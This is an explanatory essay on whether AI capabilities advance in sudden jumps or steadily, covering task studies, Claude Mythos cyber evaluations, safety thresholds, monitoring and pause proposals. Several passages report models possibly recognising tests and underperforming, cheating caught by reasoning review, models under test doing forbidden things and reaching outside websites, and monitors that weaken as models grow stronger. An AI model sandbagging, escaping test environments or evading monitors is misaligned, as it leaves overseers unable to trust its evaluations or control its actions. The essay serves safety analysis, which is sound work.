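Most work has no rating system, so researchers have to measure AI's success on samples of tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) describes two ways AI might take over such tasks. In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow group of tasks. In a rising tide, it improves gradually on nearly all tasks at once.

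The researchers, from MIT FutureTech, started with the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. They kept the tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. They prepared about 12,000 examples covering 6,648 tasks and had five models, from a pool of 41, attempt each example. People with experience of the work gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

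The models reached that standard 60% of the time, and longer tasks were only slightly harder for them. When a task took a person ten times as long, the log-odds of success fell by 0.27, which lowers the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points from the average. In METR's data on software and research tasks, the log-odds fall by 1.08. A model that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks would therefore succeed on 43% of ten-hour tasks if the log-odds fell by 0.27, and on 25% if they fell as they do in METR's data.

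Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, as expected if capabilities improve like a rising tide. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the success rate of the leading models rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If this pace continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030. They consider this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

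In the same MIT data, the length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's estimate. When length makes little difference to success, even a tiny improvement lets models complete much longer tasks at the same success rate. Each doubling adds only about 0.08 to the log-odds of success in the MIT data, compared with 0.33 in METR's. Going from 10% to 90% success on one task requires a gain of 4.4 in log-odds, which would take about 12 years at the MIT pace and about four years at METR's if task length doubles every three and a half months. Doubling times are therefore a poor way to compare how quickly AI is taking over different kinds of work.

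MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) presents abrupt jumps in capability ("crashing waves") as the exception. The study supports this for self-contained writing and analysis, where each prompt included all the information needed and models had to answer in no more than 700 words, without opening files or using other software. This leaves out much of the long, connected work in which one mistake can ruin the result. The newest models tested date from 2025, so the study cannot show whether progress became more abrupt in 2026.

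### Claude Mythos Preview

AI's cybersecurity capabilities seemed to improve more abruptly in 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested it on a simulated attack on a company network. The simulation has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the simulation, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was two months older and averaged 16 steps.

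Mythos Preview's three successes to Opus 4.6's none are weak evidence because each model had only ten attempts. If both were equally likely to finish, all three successes would go to Mythos Preview about one time in ten. Later runs gave much stronger evidence. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. If that version and Opus 4.6 were equally likely to finish, all six successes would go to Mythos Preview about once in 200 comparisons. The newer version also finished a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

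The newer version of Mythos Preview had the same name as the old one, so AISI's first results were soon out of date as a guide to the model. AISI points out that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new release.

AISI also tracks the length of shorter, separate cybersecurity tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether these results are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Its measurements are also near their ceiling, because only six tasks take a person eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

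The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to the excitement about Mythos by citing a graph by Ramez Naam and saying the model was not far off the ECI trend. Todd gives Mythos's estimated score as about 161, which he thinks may be slightly too high. Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year reaches about 159 in early April 2026. That would put Mythos a month or two ahead, too little to count as a clear break.

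Marcus and AISI can both be right because the ECI covers many subjects. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If cybersecurity made up a tenth of a broad index, a model that was seven months ahead in cybersecurity and on trend in everything else would be less than one month ahead overall.

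The lead was also uneven within cybersecurity. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at exploiting known software flaws, but could not tell how much better it was at finding new ones. In May, 21 organisations reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to companies searching their own software, so extra spending may explain much of the rise. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, found one minor flaw and four false alarms in the model's results. Older models could perhaps have found many of the flaws in other software if anyone had paid for the search, in which case part of the rise came from closing a deployment gap.

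Marcus also objects that METR's best-known figures use a success threshold of only 50%, which is too low for work that has to be reliable. This is a fair criticism when nobody checks the results, but it matters less when a user can try again. If a system succeeds 3 times in 10, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. On a well-defended network, though, the first failure might alert the defenders.

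### How long a lead lasts

The top position on the ECI changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median stay was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder, and o1 had the longest since GPT-4, at just over three months. These short leads fit Christiano's view that competition limits how far ahead anyone can get.

When a new model takes the top score, the change often means little to users. At 14 points a year, the top score rises by about two points in seven weeks. Epoch AI's table lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4, with a range of 155.8 to 167.5. With a range that wide, many new leaders may not be better than the models they replaced. The gains become obvious only after several have added up.

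Falling prices take longer to make a system obsolete. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. Better algorithms account for about a threefold fall, and cheaper hardware and competition account for the rest. If the price falls fivefold each year, an equally good replacement costs about 20% less after seven weeks, 80% less after one year and 96% less after two. The owner of the older model can delay its replacement by charging less for it.

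Prices for the best models have not fallen in the same way. Todd puts the price of Mythos at about five times the earlier level. He also notes that the cost of renting AI chips, which had historically fallen by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months. A lasting chip shortage would slow the fall in prices and keep older, smaller models competitive for longer.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also compete with older systems. Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the ECI. At the usual pace, an 8-point gain takes about seven months, so the four-month estimate is uncertain. In April 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6, compared with 150.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5 eight months earlier. A company with suitable computers could then run a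 model of about GPT-5's ability without paying OpenAI for each use.

### Why old systems stay in use

Changing systems costs money even when the new one is better and cheaper. Suppose a firm pays $10,000 a month for an old model, and testing a replacement and rewriting the software around it would cost $60,000. If the replacement costs a third as much to run, the firm saves about $6,700 a month and recovers the cost of switching in nine months. A firm that spends $500 a month would need 15 years to recover the same cost. Mertens and colleagues suggest that such costs could limit adoption, especially among smaller firms.

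Some users prefer the old system. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, reports that within days of GPT-5's release, more than 4,000 people signed a petition asking OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. GPT-5 scores about 20 points higher than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o on the ECI, but a benchmark index does not measure everything people like about a chatbot.

Other customers cannot get the new system at all. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Nine days after the announcement, it released Claude Opus 4.7 more widely. Opus 4.7 had an ECI score of 156.2, less than a point above Opus 4.6. So Opus 4.6 was no longer a fair guide to AI's cyber abilities, even though it was still close to the best model most of Anthropic's customers could buy.

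These obstacles help explain the deployment gap. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 21% of US workers said in late 2025 that they did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16% a year earlier. Adoption has been quick by historical standards. Within two years of ChatGPT's release, 39% of US adults under 65 had used generative AI, nearly double the share who had personal computers three years after those went on sale. But AI itself has improved faster. Margondai and colleagues found that on well-defined tasks, models have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to matching or exceeding it in one to two years.

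The gap can widen even while adoption grows. Suppose AI can complete 60% of a firm's text-based tasks and the firm tries it on 10% of them. AI then completes 6% of the tasks, which leaves a gap of 54 percentage points. A year later, AI can complete 70% and the firm tries it on 15%. AI now completes 10.5% of the tasks, but the gap has grown to 59.5 points.

Benchmark scores can also make the gap look larger than it is. Models may have seen some of the questions in training, and companies often test their own products. Mertens and colleagues gave the models all the information they needed, but a firm might have to collect that information from several departments or might not be allowed to share it. Some of the apparent gap is therefore work that AI cannot yet do under ordinary conditions.

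When a firm replaces an old system, it may skip several generations. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 would raise its model's ECI score by about 32 points in a day, equal to more than two years of progress at the recent pace. The firm's staff would experience a sudden jump even if the best models had improved steadily.

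## How a jump invalidates safety assumptions

If a developer relies on an outdated safety assessment, its safeguards may no longer match what the newest models can do. Developers justify a release with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Much of the evidence concerns what the model cannot do, so a more capable model can invalidate the argument even if every safeguard works as before.

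Developers try to prepare for jumps in capability with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which their own rules or a law require stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR survey that found such thresholds in nine of twelve published safety policies. A threshold helps only if someone notices in time that a model has reached it.

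### Five assumptions about what a model can do

The most basic safety assumption is that a model cannot do some dangerous task, such as running a cyberattack from start to finish. While this is true, it matters little whether the model would agree to try. Once a stronger model can do the task, the developer has to rely on refusals, monitoring and limits on access. Better elicitation can also enable an existing model to do the task later.

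To show that a model lacks an ability, a developer needs tests hard enough for the model to fail. A model that passes nearly everything could be slightly or vastly better than the test requires. A stronger model may also recognise a test and behave differently, which makes even a low score hard to interpret. Anterola and colleagues describe trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models helped people with biological protocols that could be misused. Claude Opus 4 raised scores 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold, just short of the twofold gain Anthropic set in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 appeared slightly less helpful. The samples were small, so the drop could be due to chance, but the model might also have recognised the trial and underperformed.

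Developers also assume that people or weaker models can check a strong model's work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model reviewed another's actions for signs of a second, hidden task. Detection accuracy depended on the two models' relative strength. A jump in the working model's capability can therefore make an unchanged monitor less accurate.

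*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Stronger models can widen this gap by producing more work to review and raising the stakes of each decision. Researchers who no longer write the code may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

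Reviewers often rely on the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. When METR assessed GPT-5, it had an AI system review this reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it caught many cases of cheating. A stronger model might write fewer steps for the same task, or leave out what matters. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

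People who test dangerous abilities assume that nothing the model does will have effects outside the test environment. But a stronger model may quickly find a fault in the environment that a weaker one might never find. Containment matters most in tests of hacking, which are also the tests most likely to reveal a model that can escape the environment.

### How long a safety margin lasts

If an ability grows exponentially, as METR's time horizon has, a short formula gives the time before models reach a dangerous level:

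Time left = doubling time × log₂(danger level / measured level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two levels. For example, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. If the hypothetical danger threshold is 40 hours, the model is 1.74 doublings away, because 40 is 3.33 times 12.

| Starting point | Doublings left | Time left if horizons double every 4 months | Time left if they double every 7 months |
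|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, as measured | 1.74 | 7.0 months | 12.2 months |
| 34 hours, after a jump worth 1.5 doublings | 0.24 | 0.9 months | 1.7 months |
| 5 hours, the low end of METR's range | 3.00 | 12.0 months | 21.0 months |
| 66 hours, the high end of METR's range | −0.72 | None | None |

A jump of 1.5 doublings reduces the margin from seven months to about one. Measurement error can matter just as much, since a model whose horizon is at the high end of METR's range would already be past the danger level. At the faster pace, a new harness that doubled an existing model's horizon would use up four months of the margin.

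The formula also shows when work on a safeguard has to start:

Warning level = danger level / 2^(time needed / doubling time)

If the safeguard takes six months to build and horizons double every four months, work must start when models reach a 14-hour horizon. To allow for a jump of 1.5 doublings, it must start at 5 hours. A developer that first considered the problem at 12 hours would be too late to allow for the jump.

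Nobody knows the danger level, which makes it the weakest input. If it were 20 hours instead of 40, the seven months would shrink to three. METR's horizon also cannot be converted directly into skill at, say, biology. The calculation still helps judge how often to repeat an assessment, because horizons that double every four months grow eightfold between annual reports. Bengio and colleagues published an interim update to the first *International AI Safety Report* within its first year for this kind of reason.

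### How the assumptions fared in 2026

| Assumption | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The model cannot do the dangerous task | Failed for cyberattacks, by OpenAI's rating. Held for novel biological weapons, by Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview |
| Tests are hard enough to show this | Failed for several important tests |
| People or weaker models can check the work | Under strain, with no decisive public test |
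| Written reasoning is informative | Unsettled for the newest models |
| The test environment holds | Failed at more than one company |
| Access controls work | One safeguard had a long gap that had nothing to do with a jump |
| Physical obstacles stop an attacker | No public sign of failure, but no direct test |

The clearest failure was in cybersecurity. OpenAI's High level covers models that remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, according to the wording Anterola and colleagues reproduce. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated that model as High in February. *Path to Astra* (2026) named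 GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model on 1 September.

In February, a reader of OpenAI's ratings could assume that none of its released models was Critical, but seven months later that was no longer true. The models' abilities may have grown even faster than the ratings suggest, because OpenAI applied the High rating to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution and the model might not have reached that level.

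The same change would not have shown up under other companies' rules. Anterola and colleagues note that Google DeepMind has only one cyber threshold, roughly equivalent to High, and that Anthropic dropped cybersecurity from its policy in February without having defined a threshold for it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi finds it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core threats. He understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks a developer has to deal with them in practice.

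Several tests also became too easy. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of AI research ability had saturated. Anterola and colleagues report the same for a set of long questions about biological threats. A developer can write harder tests, but this takes time. METR warned in May that its tasks were too short, and its results from longer ones came six months later, in November. At a four-month doubling time, six months is 1.5 doublings, as much as the jump in the example above.

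Since July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have reported that models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*. Some models reached the internet and intruded on outside sites, without significant consequences so far.

The evidence on checking is harder to interpret. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. An automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. Another system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards, and about 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers.

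These figures show that people can handle the cases they receive, but not how many serious cases the automated systems missed. Few alarms could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitors were weak. The workload will also grow. If agents made ten times as many decisions and the rate of serious cases stayed the same, people would have to review 500 a week or let automated systems settle more of them.

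The best public evidence on written reasoning is a forecast by Jakub Pachocki. In an article for OpenAI, he expects the main current methods of auditing a model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intended) to become less reliable as pretraining improves. He also expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested or trained. His access to OpenAI's internal results gives his view some weight, but he doesn't say how quickly the methods will become less reliable.

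### Anthropic's early warning threshold

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and plans to have stronger protections in place by the time it is reached. These include making its models harder to steal and monitoring everything that happens in its AI development (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). Either of two developments would meet the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is two years' worth of progress in one year, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and even faster progress seems likely to follow.

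METR had found problems with Anthropic's evidence well before anyone thought the threshold was close. Anthropic's February risk report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. It objected to the small sample in a staff survey and to Anthropic's counting of a missing answer as a negative one. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR asked for more leading indicators, which are measures that change before the outcome they predict.

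By August, Anthropic was using leading indicators. It still judged that it had not met the threshold, but SiliconANGLE quotes the company as saying it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. METR reviewed this part of the report and published its findings on 5 November. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models as of 15 July, the report's cut-off date, was low. METR thought these models had plausibly crossed the threshold, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not, according to Zinner.

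The two positions are close. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference matters because the rule imposes new duties at a factor of two, and a reader of the public version would have thought there was more room left before they applied.

The timing is a bigger problem than the wording. METR's review appeared 113 days after the cut-off date, nearly one doubling at a four-month pace, and by then Anthropic had finished training three more models. The finding of low risk was probably correct, but it applied to models Anthropic had already surpassed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

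Anthropic changed its position within days of the review. In its first prospectus for a public share sale, on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it amended the filing again to announce that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had concluded in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both can be true, because Anthropic assessed one model in the system card and the direction of the research in the filing.

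Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had reached a similar conclusion on 6 November. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she compared METR's public findings with Anthropic's policy and judged that the company had already crossed the threshold. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

### Thresholds that look backward

Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for automated AI research that depends on the observed rate of progress. An auditor measures progress, works out a baseline trend and checks whether a new model breaks it. Companies with different rules can use the same procedure, and an outsider can repeat it. Anterola and colleagues say it covers the language all three leading companies already use.

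Such a threshold can detect faster progress only after someone has trained and tested a model that breaks the trend, and the research behind that progress happened even earlier. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, detecting a doubling in the pace of progress took about three months. Before anyone had begun to respond, a company moving twice as fast would have made as much progress as it used to make in six months.

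Anthropic avoids part of this delay because its policy counts expected doublings as well as observed ones. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. In the November filing, Anthropic doesn't say which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and it removed forecasts for future models from METR's public assessment. Even full access would not settle the question. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained very uncertain about how to combine it.

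An auditor therefore has to choose between a late signal that others can verify and an early one that they mostly have to trust. The frequent false alarms in those simulations make the choice harder. Acting on forecasts would do fairly little harm if a false alarm only meant a few extra months of monitoring, but much more if it meant stopping a large training run.

Models can also reach a dangerous level while progress continues at its usual rate, and a threshold based on pace would miss this. The Epoch Capabilities Index was roughly on trend in 2026, yet OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity. A measure of pace can show that there is less time to prepare, but somebody still has to test for each dangerous ability separately.

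### Safeguards that improve with capability

A stronger model can also help to protect against misuse. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its own safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for reporting them. The goal covered the classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic made the comparison itself, but the result suggests that some defences can keep pace as models improve.

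Chan and colleagues give other reasons for optimism. AI agents leave far more detailed records of their work than people do, and a company can monitor the agents continuously, which human employees would not accept. AI can also take over routine research and give people more time for oversight.

The main dispute is whether these gains will be fast enough. Chan and colleagues warn that safety may be harder to speed up than capability because it is harder to measure, especially if models hide their mistakes. Pachocki expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but probably not quickly enough to make it acceptable to accelerate pretraining as much as possible. Business Today reports that around 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research went to safety work during one week in July. Anthropic calls this a conservative estimate, and some safety research depends more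 on people than on computers.

The public also had some warning, because OpenAI said on 7 August, almost four weeks before it began to release Astra, that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. Planners could have anticipated Astra's general level of ability from the steady trend in the Epoch index, but not the size of its gain in cybersecurity. Four weeks is enough to restrict access or delay a release, but probably not to secure the software that a Critical model could attack. A warning before release also does not address the risks of testing and using a model inside a company.

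### Limits that depend less on ability

Some safeguards work without any assumption about what a model can do. A smarter model does not make it less effective for a company to refuse a customer access or for a laboratory supplier to refuse an order. These controls can still fail for ordinary reasons. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its classifier safeguards had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons for that period.

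When access controls run on software, their effectiveness also depends more on how capable the model is. Controls that stop people may not stop a model that is good at finding software flaws, whether a thief uses the model or the model acts on its own. Developers therefore need to test these controls against both human attackers and their strongest models.

Physical obstacles can limit an attacker's chance of success even when AI improves the planning. Suppose an attack needs a plan, which an attacker gets right 20% of the time, and difficult practical work, which succeeds 1% of the time. The chance of success is 0.2%. If AI raises the success rate for planning to 90%, the overall chance rises only to 0.9%, because the practical work still usually fails. But if automation then raises the success rate for practical work to 10%, the overall chance becomes 9%. Anterola and colleagues think this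 second change has begun in biology, as laboratory automation and specialised AI tools reduce the need for hands-on skill. They still consider the physical barriers effective, but describe relying on them as a "time-limited assumption". Nobody can check their estimates against real attacks, because sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare.

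## Development limits and the argument about pausing

Better testing and oversight can shorten the time between a jump in capability and the developer's response. Limits on development could give people more time to respond, but critics argue that ending a limit might cause a jump. The dispute became more practical in autumn 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their training and called for industry-wide limits.

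### Testing intervals and safety margins

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to repeat its tests for dangerous abilities whenever effective compute rose fourfold, even in the middle of a training run, and at least every three months to account for better fine-tuning and tools. The company also aimed to set the warning level below the danger level by a margin equal to a sixfold rise in effective compute.

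The margin between the warning level and the danger level has to be larger than the growth in effective compute between tests. Suppose the margin is sixfold and a model falls just short of the warning level. By the next test, effective compute will have grown at most fourfold, and it would have to grow another 1.5-fold to reach the danger level. If effective compute grows 8.6-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply, a fourfold rise takes about eight months, and the developer then has a little over two months to respond. With a threefold margin, the model could pass the danger level before the next test.

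This schedule suits abilities that grow with training, even if training speeds up. It can fail when someone finds a better way to use a finished model. Davidson and colleagues estimate that, on some tasks, such improvements are equivalent to using 5 to 20 times the training compute. If effective compute had already risen by more than a fifth since the last test, even a fivefold gain would take the total increase past the sixfold margin. Testers also need to see some sign of an ability well before it becomes dangerous, and there may be none if the ability appears abruptly.

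Anthropic loosened the schedule in October 2024 by allowing six months of post-training improvements between full assessments instead of three. The policy version that took effect in February 2026 relies mainly on regular risk reports and a public roadmap for safety work.

### Forecasts, staged release and embedded evaluators

Before training, a developer can also write down the loss and benchmark scores it expects, then compare them with the results. A model that does much better than forecast needs new safety tests before anyone uses it, even inside the company. The comparison can reveal a surprising general gain as soon as training ends, but not a new ability that appears while the loss is as predicted. The forecast range also has to be narrow enough for a jump to fall outside it. Epoch AI's range for September 2024 ran from about 127 to 138 on its index, so o1-preview would not have triggered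 new tests.

In a staged release, a few trusted customers get the model first, and the developer widens access as it learns more. These early customers may find abilities that the developer missed, while there are still few enough users to monitor. Rare discoveries will usually come after access has widened. If one user in 10,000 would find a dangerous new method, there is only about a 5% chance that any of the first 500 users will.

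Staged release doesn't slow progress inside a company. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's view that research is unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would widen the gap between internal and public models.

Embedded evaluators could see those internal models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). An outside team would work permanently at the company, with roughly the same access as employees, much as supervisors do in some banks. It would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the resulting models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to adopt the idea, according to Outlook India. Anthropic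 had begun working with such evaluators by late November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

Evaluators with this access could notice a jump months before the public does. They could still miss an ability that nobody has thought to test. Outsiders will also learn little if the company can remove the most important findings, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.

### A waiting period before a model helps with research

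Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposes five elements for a US law: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the period. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which exempts safety research.

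A waiting period delays research by less than its full length because research continues with the previous model. If a company finishes a new model every 120 days, and each one makes research 1.2 times as fast as the last, a 14-day wait delays research by about two days per model and a 90-day wait by about 15. The delay recurs with every model and grows if later models speed up research more.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, modelled these delays in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The table shows his median estimates of how long each measure would delay two milestones. The estimates are very uncertain. The first two rows assume that companies apply the rule throughout the period of rapid progress.

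| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities generally | |

A waiting period mainly guards against jumps caused by AI improving AI. It would not prevent a jump caused by a larger training run or a better harness. A waiting period also depends on a clear line between capability research and safety research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic draws this line for itself.

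### Limits tied to perplexity

In the OpenAI article that gave the company's loss figures, Pachocki proposes a limit on the models themselves. He calls for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until people got better at understanding and monitoring AI. The improvement would have to be concrete, such as a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Developers would then agree on the next limit and what they had to achieve before crossing it.

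A cap on training compute doesn't limit progress from better algorithms, but a limit on loss covers gains from both compute and algorithms. The loss limit also applies equally whether a person or an AI found the better algorithm. This matters to Pachocki because he thinks AI could produce a rush of advances in pretraining as early as 2027. Developers can measure loss throughout a training run, so they could stop at the limit rather than find out afterwards that they had passed it.

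The proposal lacks the details needed to enforce it. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki did not give a first limit or a date. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), an IBTimes Australia article citing Reuters, adds that he did not specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

Microsoft gave the most practical response with its figure of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, which is directly comparable with OpenAI's figures because both companies use the same tokenizer. The measure that Suleyman suggested for companies with different tokenizers is:

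Bits per byte = total loss / (number of bytes × ln 2)

A total loss of 225 nats on a 1,000-byte file is about 0.32 bits per byte, regardless of how many tokens the file is split into. The companies would still need a shared dataset, and Suleyman said that Microsoft's access to OpenAI's was a special case.

A binding limit would also make companies close to it want a high measured loss, instead of the low one they want today. A company could leave some code out of its training data, which would raise its loss on code more than it reduced the model's other abilities. Evaluators would therefore need to test the pretrained model on several kinds of text, some of them secret.

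The most serious objection is that pretraining is only part of what makes a model capable. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, argues that perplexity cannot show what an agent will do once it has access to real systems. He would instead test agents in an isolated environment to see how well they complete tasks and whether they stay within their permissions. OpenAI's history supports him. A 2023 agreement not to go below GPT-4's loss would have ruled out few of the company's models before 2026, even though reasoning had made them far more capable. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover such gains, but he does not say what those measurements are.

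Hindustan Times reported that perplexity figures from other laboratories were unavailable. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and US securities law may have made it harder to publish such figures immediately afterwards. In his second essay, Amodei favours a different kind of limit, which would block models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Lifland prefers to cap the compute that companies can use for AI research.

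Google's position is less clear. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express reports that the head of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September essay within two days, but that DeepMind researchers later criticised perplexity as a measure. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost and therefore a weak source, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

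### How a pause could store up a jump

Critics of limits worry about what happens when they end. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses "overhang" here to mean how far leading laboratories could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to. The argument that a pause increases this overhang has four premises:

1. Companies keep buying chips and finding better algorithms during the pause.
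2. They cannot use them for larger training runs until it ends.
3. The pause ends suddenly, either on schedule or because an agreement breaks down.
4. Developers then use everything they have stored up, and capabilities quickly catch up.

If the compute available for training grows fivefold a year during a two-year cap, developers could increase their largest run 25-fold in one step when the cap ends. If companies buy fewer chips and the stock only doubles each year, the step is fourfold. Better algorithms could make the step larger. The table adds a threefold annual gain from algorithms and uses Ho and colleagues' central estimate of how ability rises with compute.

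| What builds up over two years | Rise in effective compute | Gain in index points | Equivalent at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, doubling each year | 4-fold | 6 | 5 months |
| Chips, growing fivefold each year | 25-fold | 13 | 11 months |
| Chips doubling, plus algorithms | 36-fold | 14 | 12 months |
| Chips growing fivefold, plus algorithms | 225-fold | 22 | 19 months |

Two years of ordinary progress would add 28 points, so in each of these cases AI ends up no more capable than it would have been without the pause. The danger is the speed of the change. If developers gained 22 points within six months of the pause ending, progress would be about three times as fast as usual. A gain of 6 points in the same period would be slightly slower than usual, and there would be no jump. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much hardware and research companies accumulate during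 the pause.

### Would the hardware and ideas keep accumulating?

Companies may invest less if they cannot train new models. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will increase compute in stages, checking what each set of products earns before paying for the next. A long pause would interrupt this cycle, but companies could still earn money from existing models, many of which people barely use. Semafor's *View* argues that current capabilities could support years of economic growth if there were enough data centres to deliver them. Many of the chips companies bought for this purpose could later train new models.

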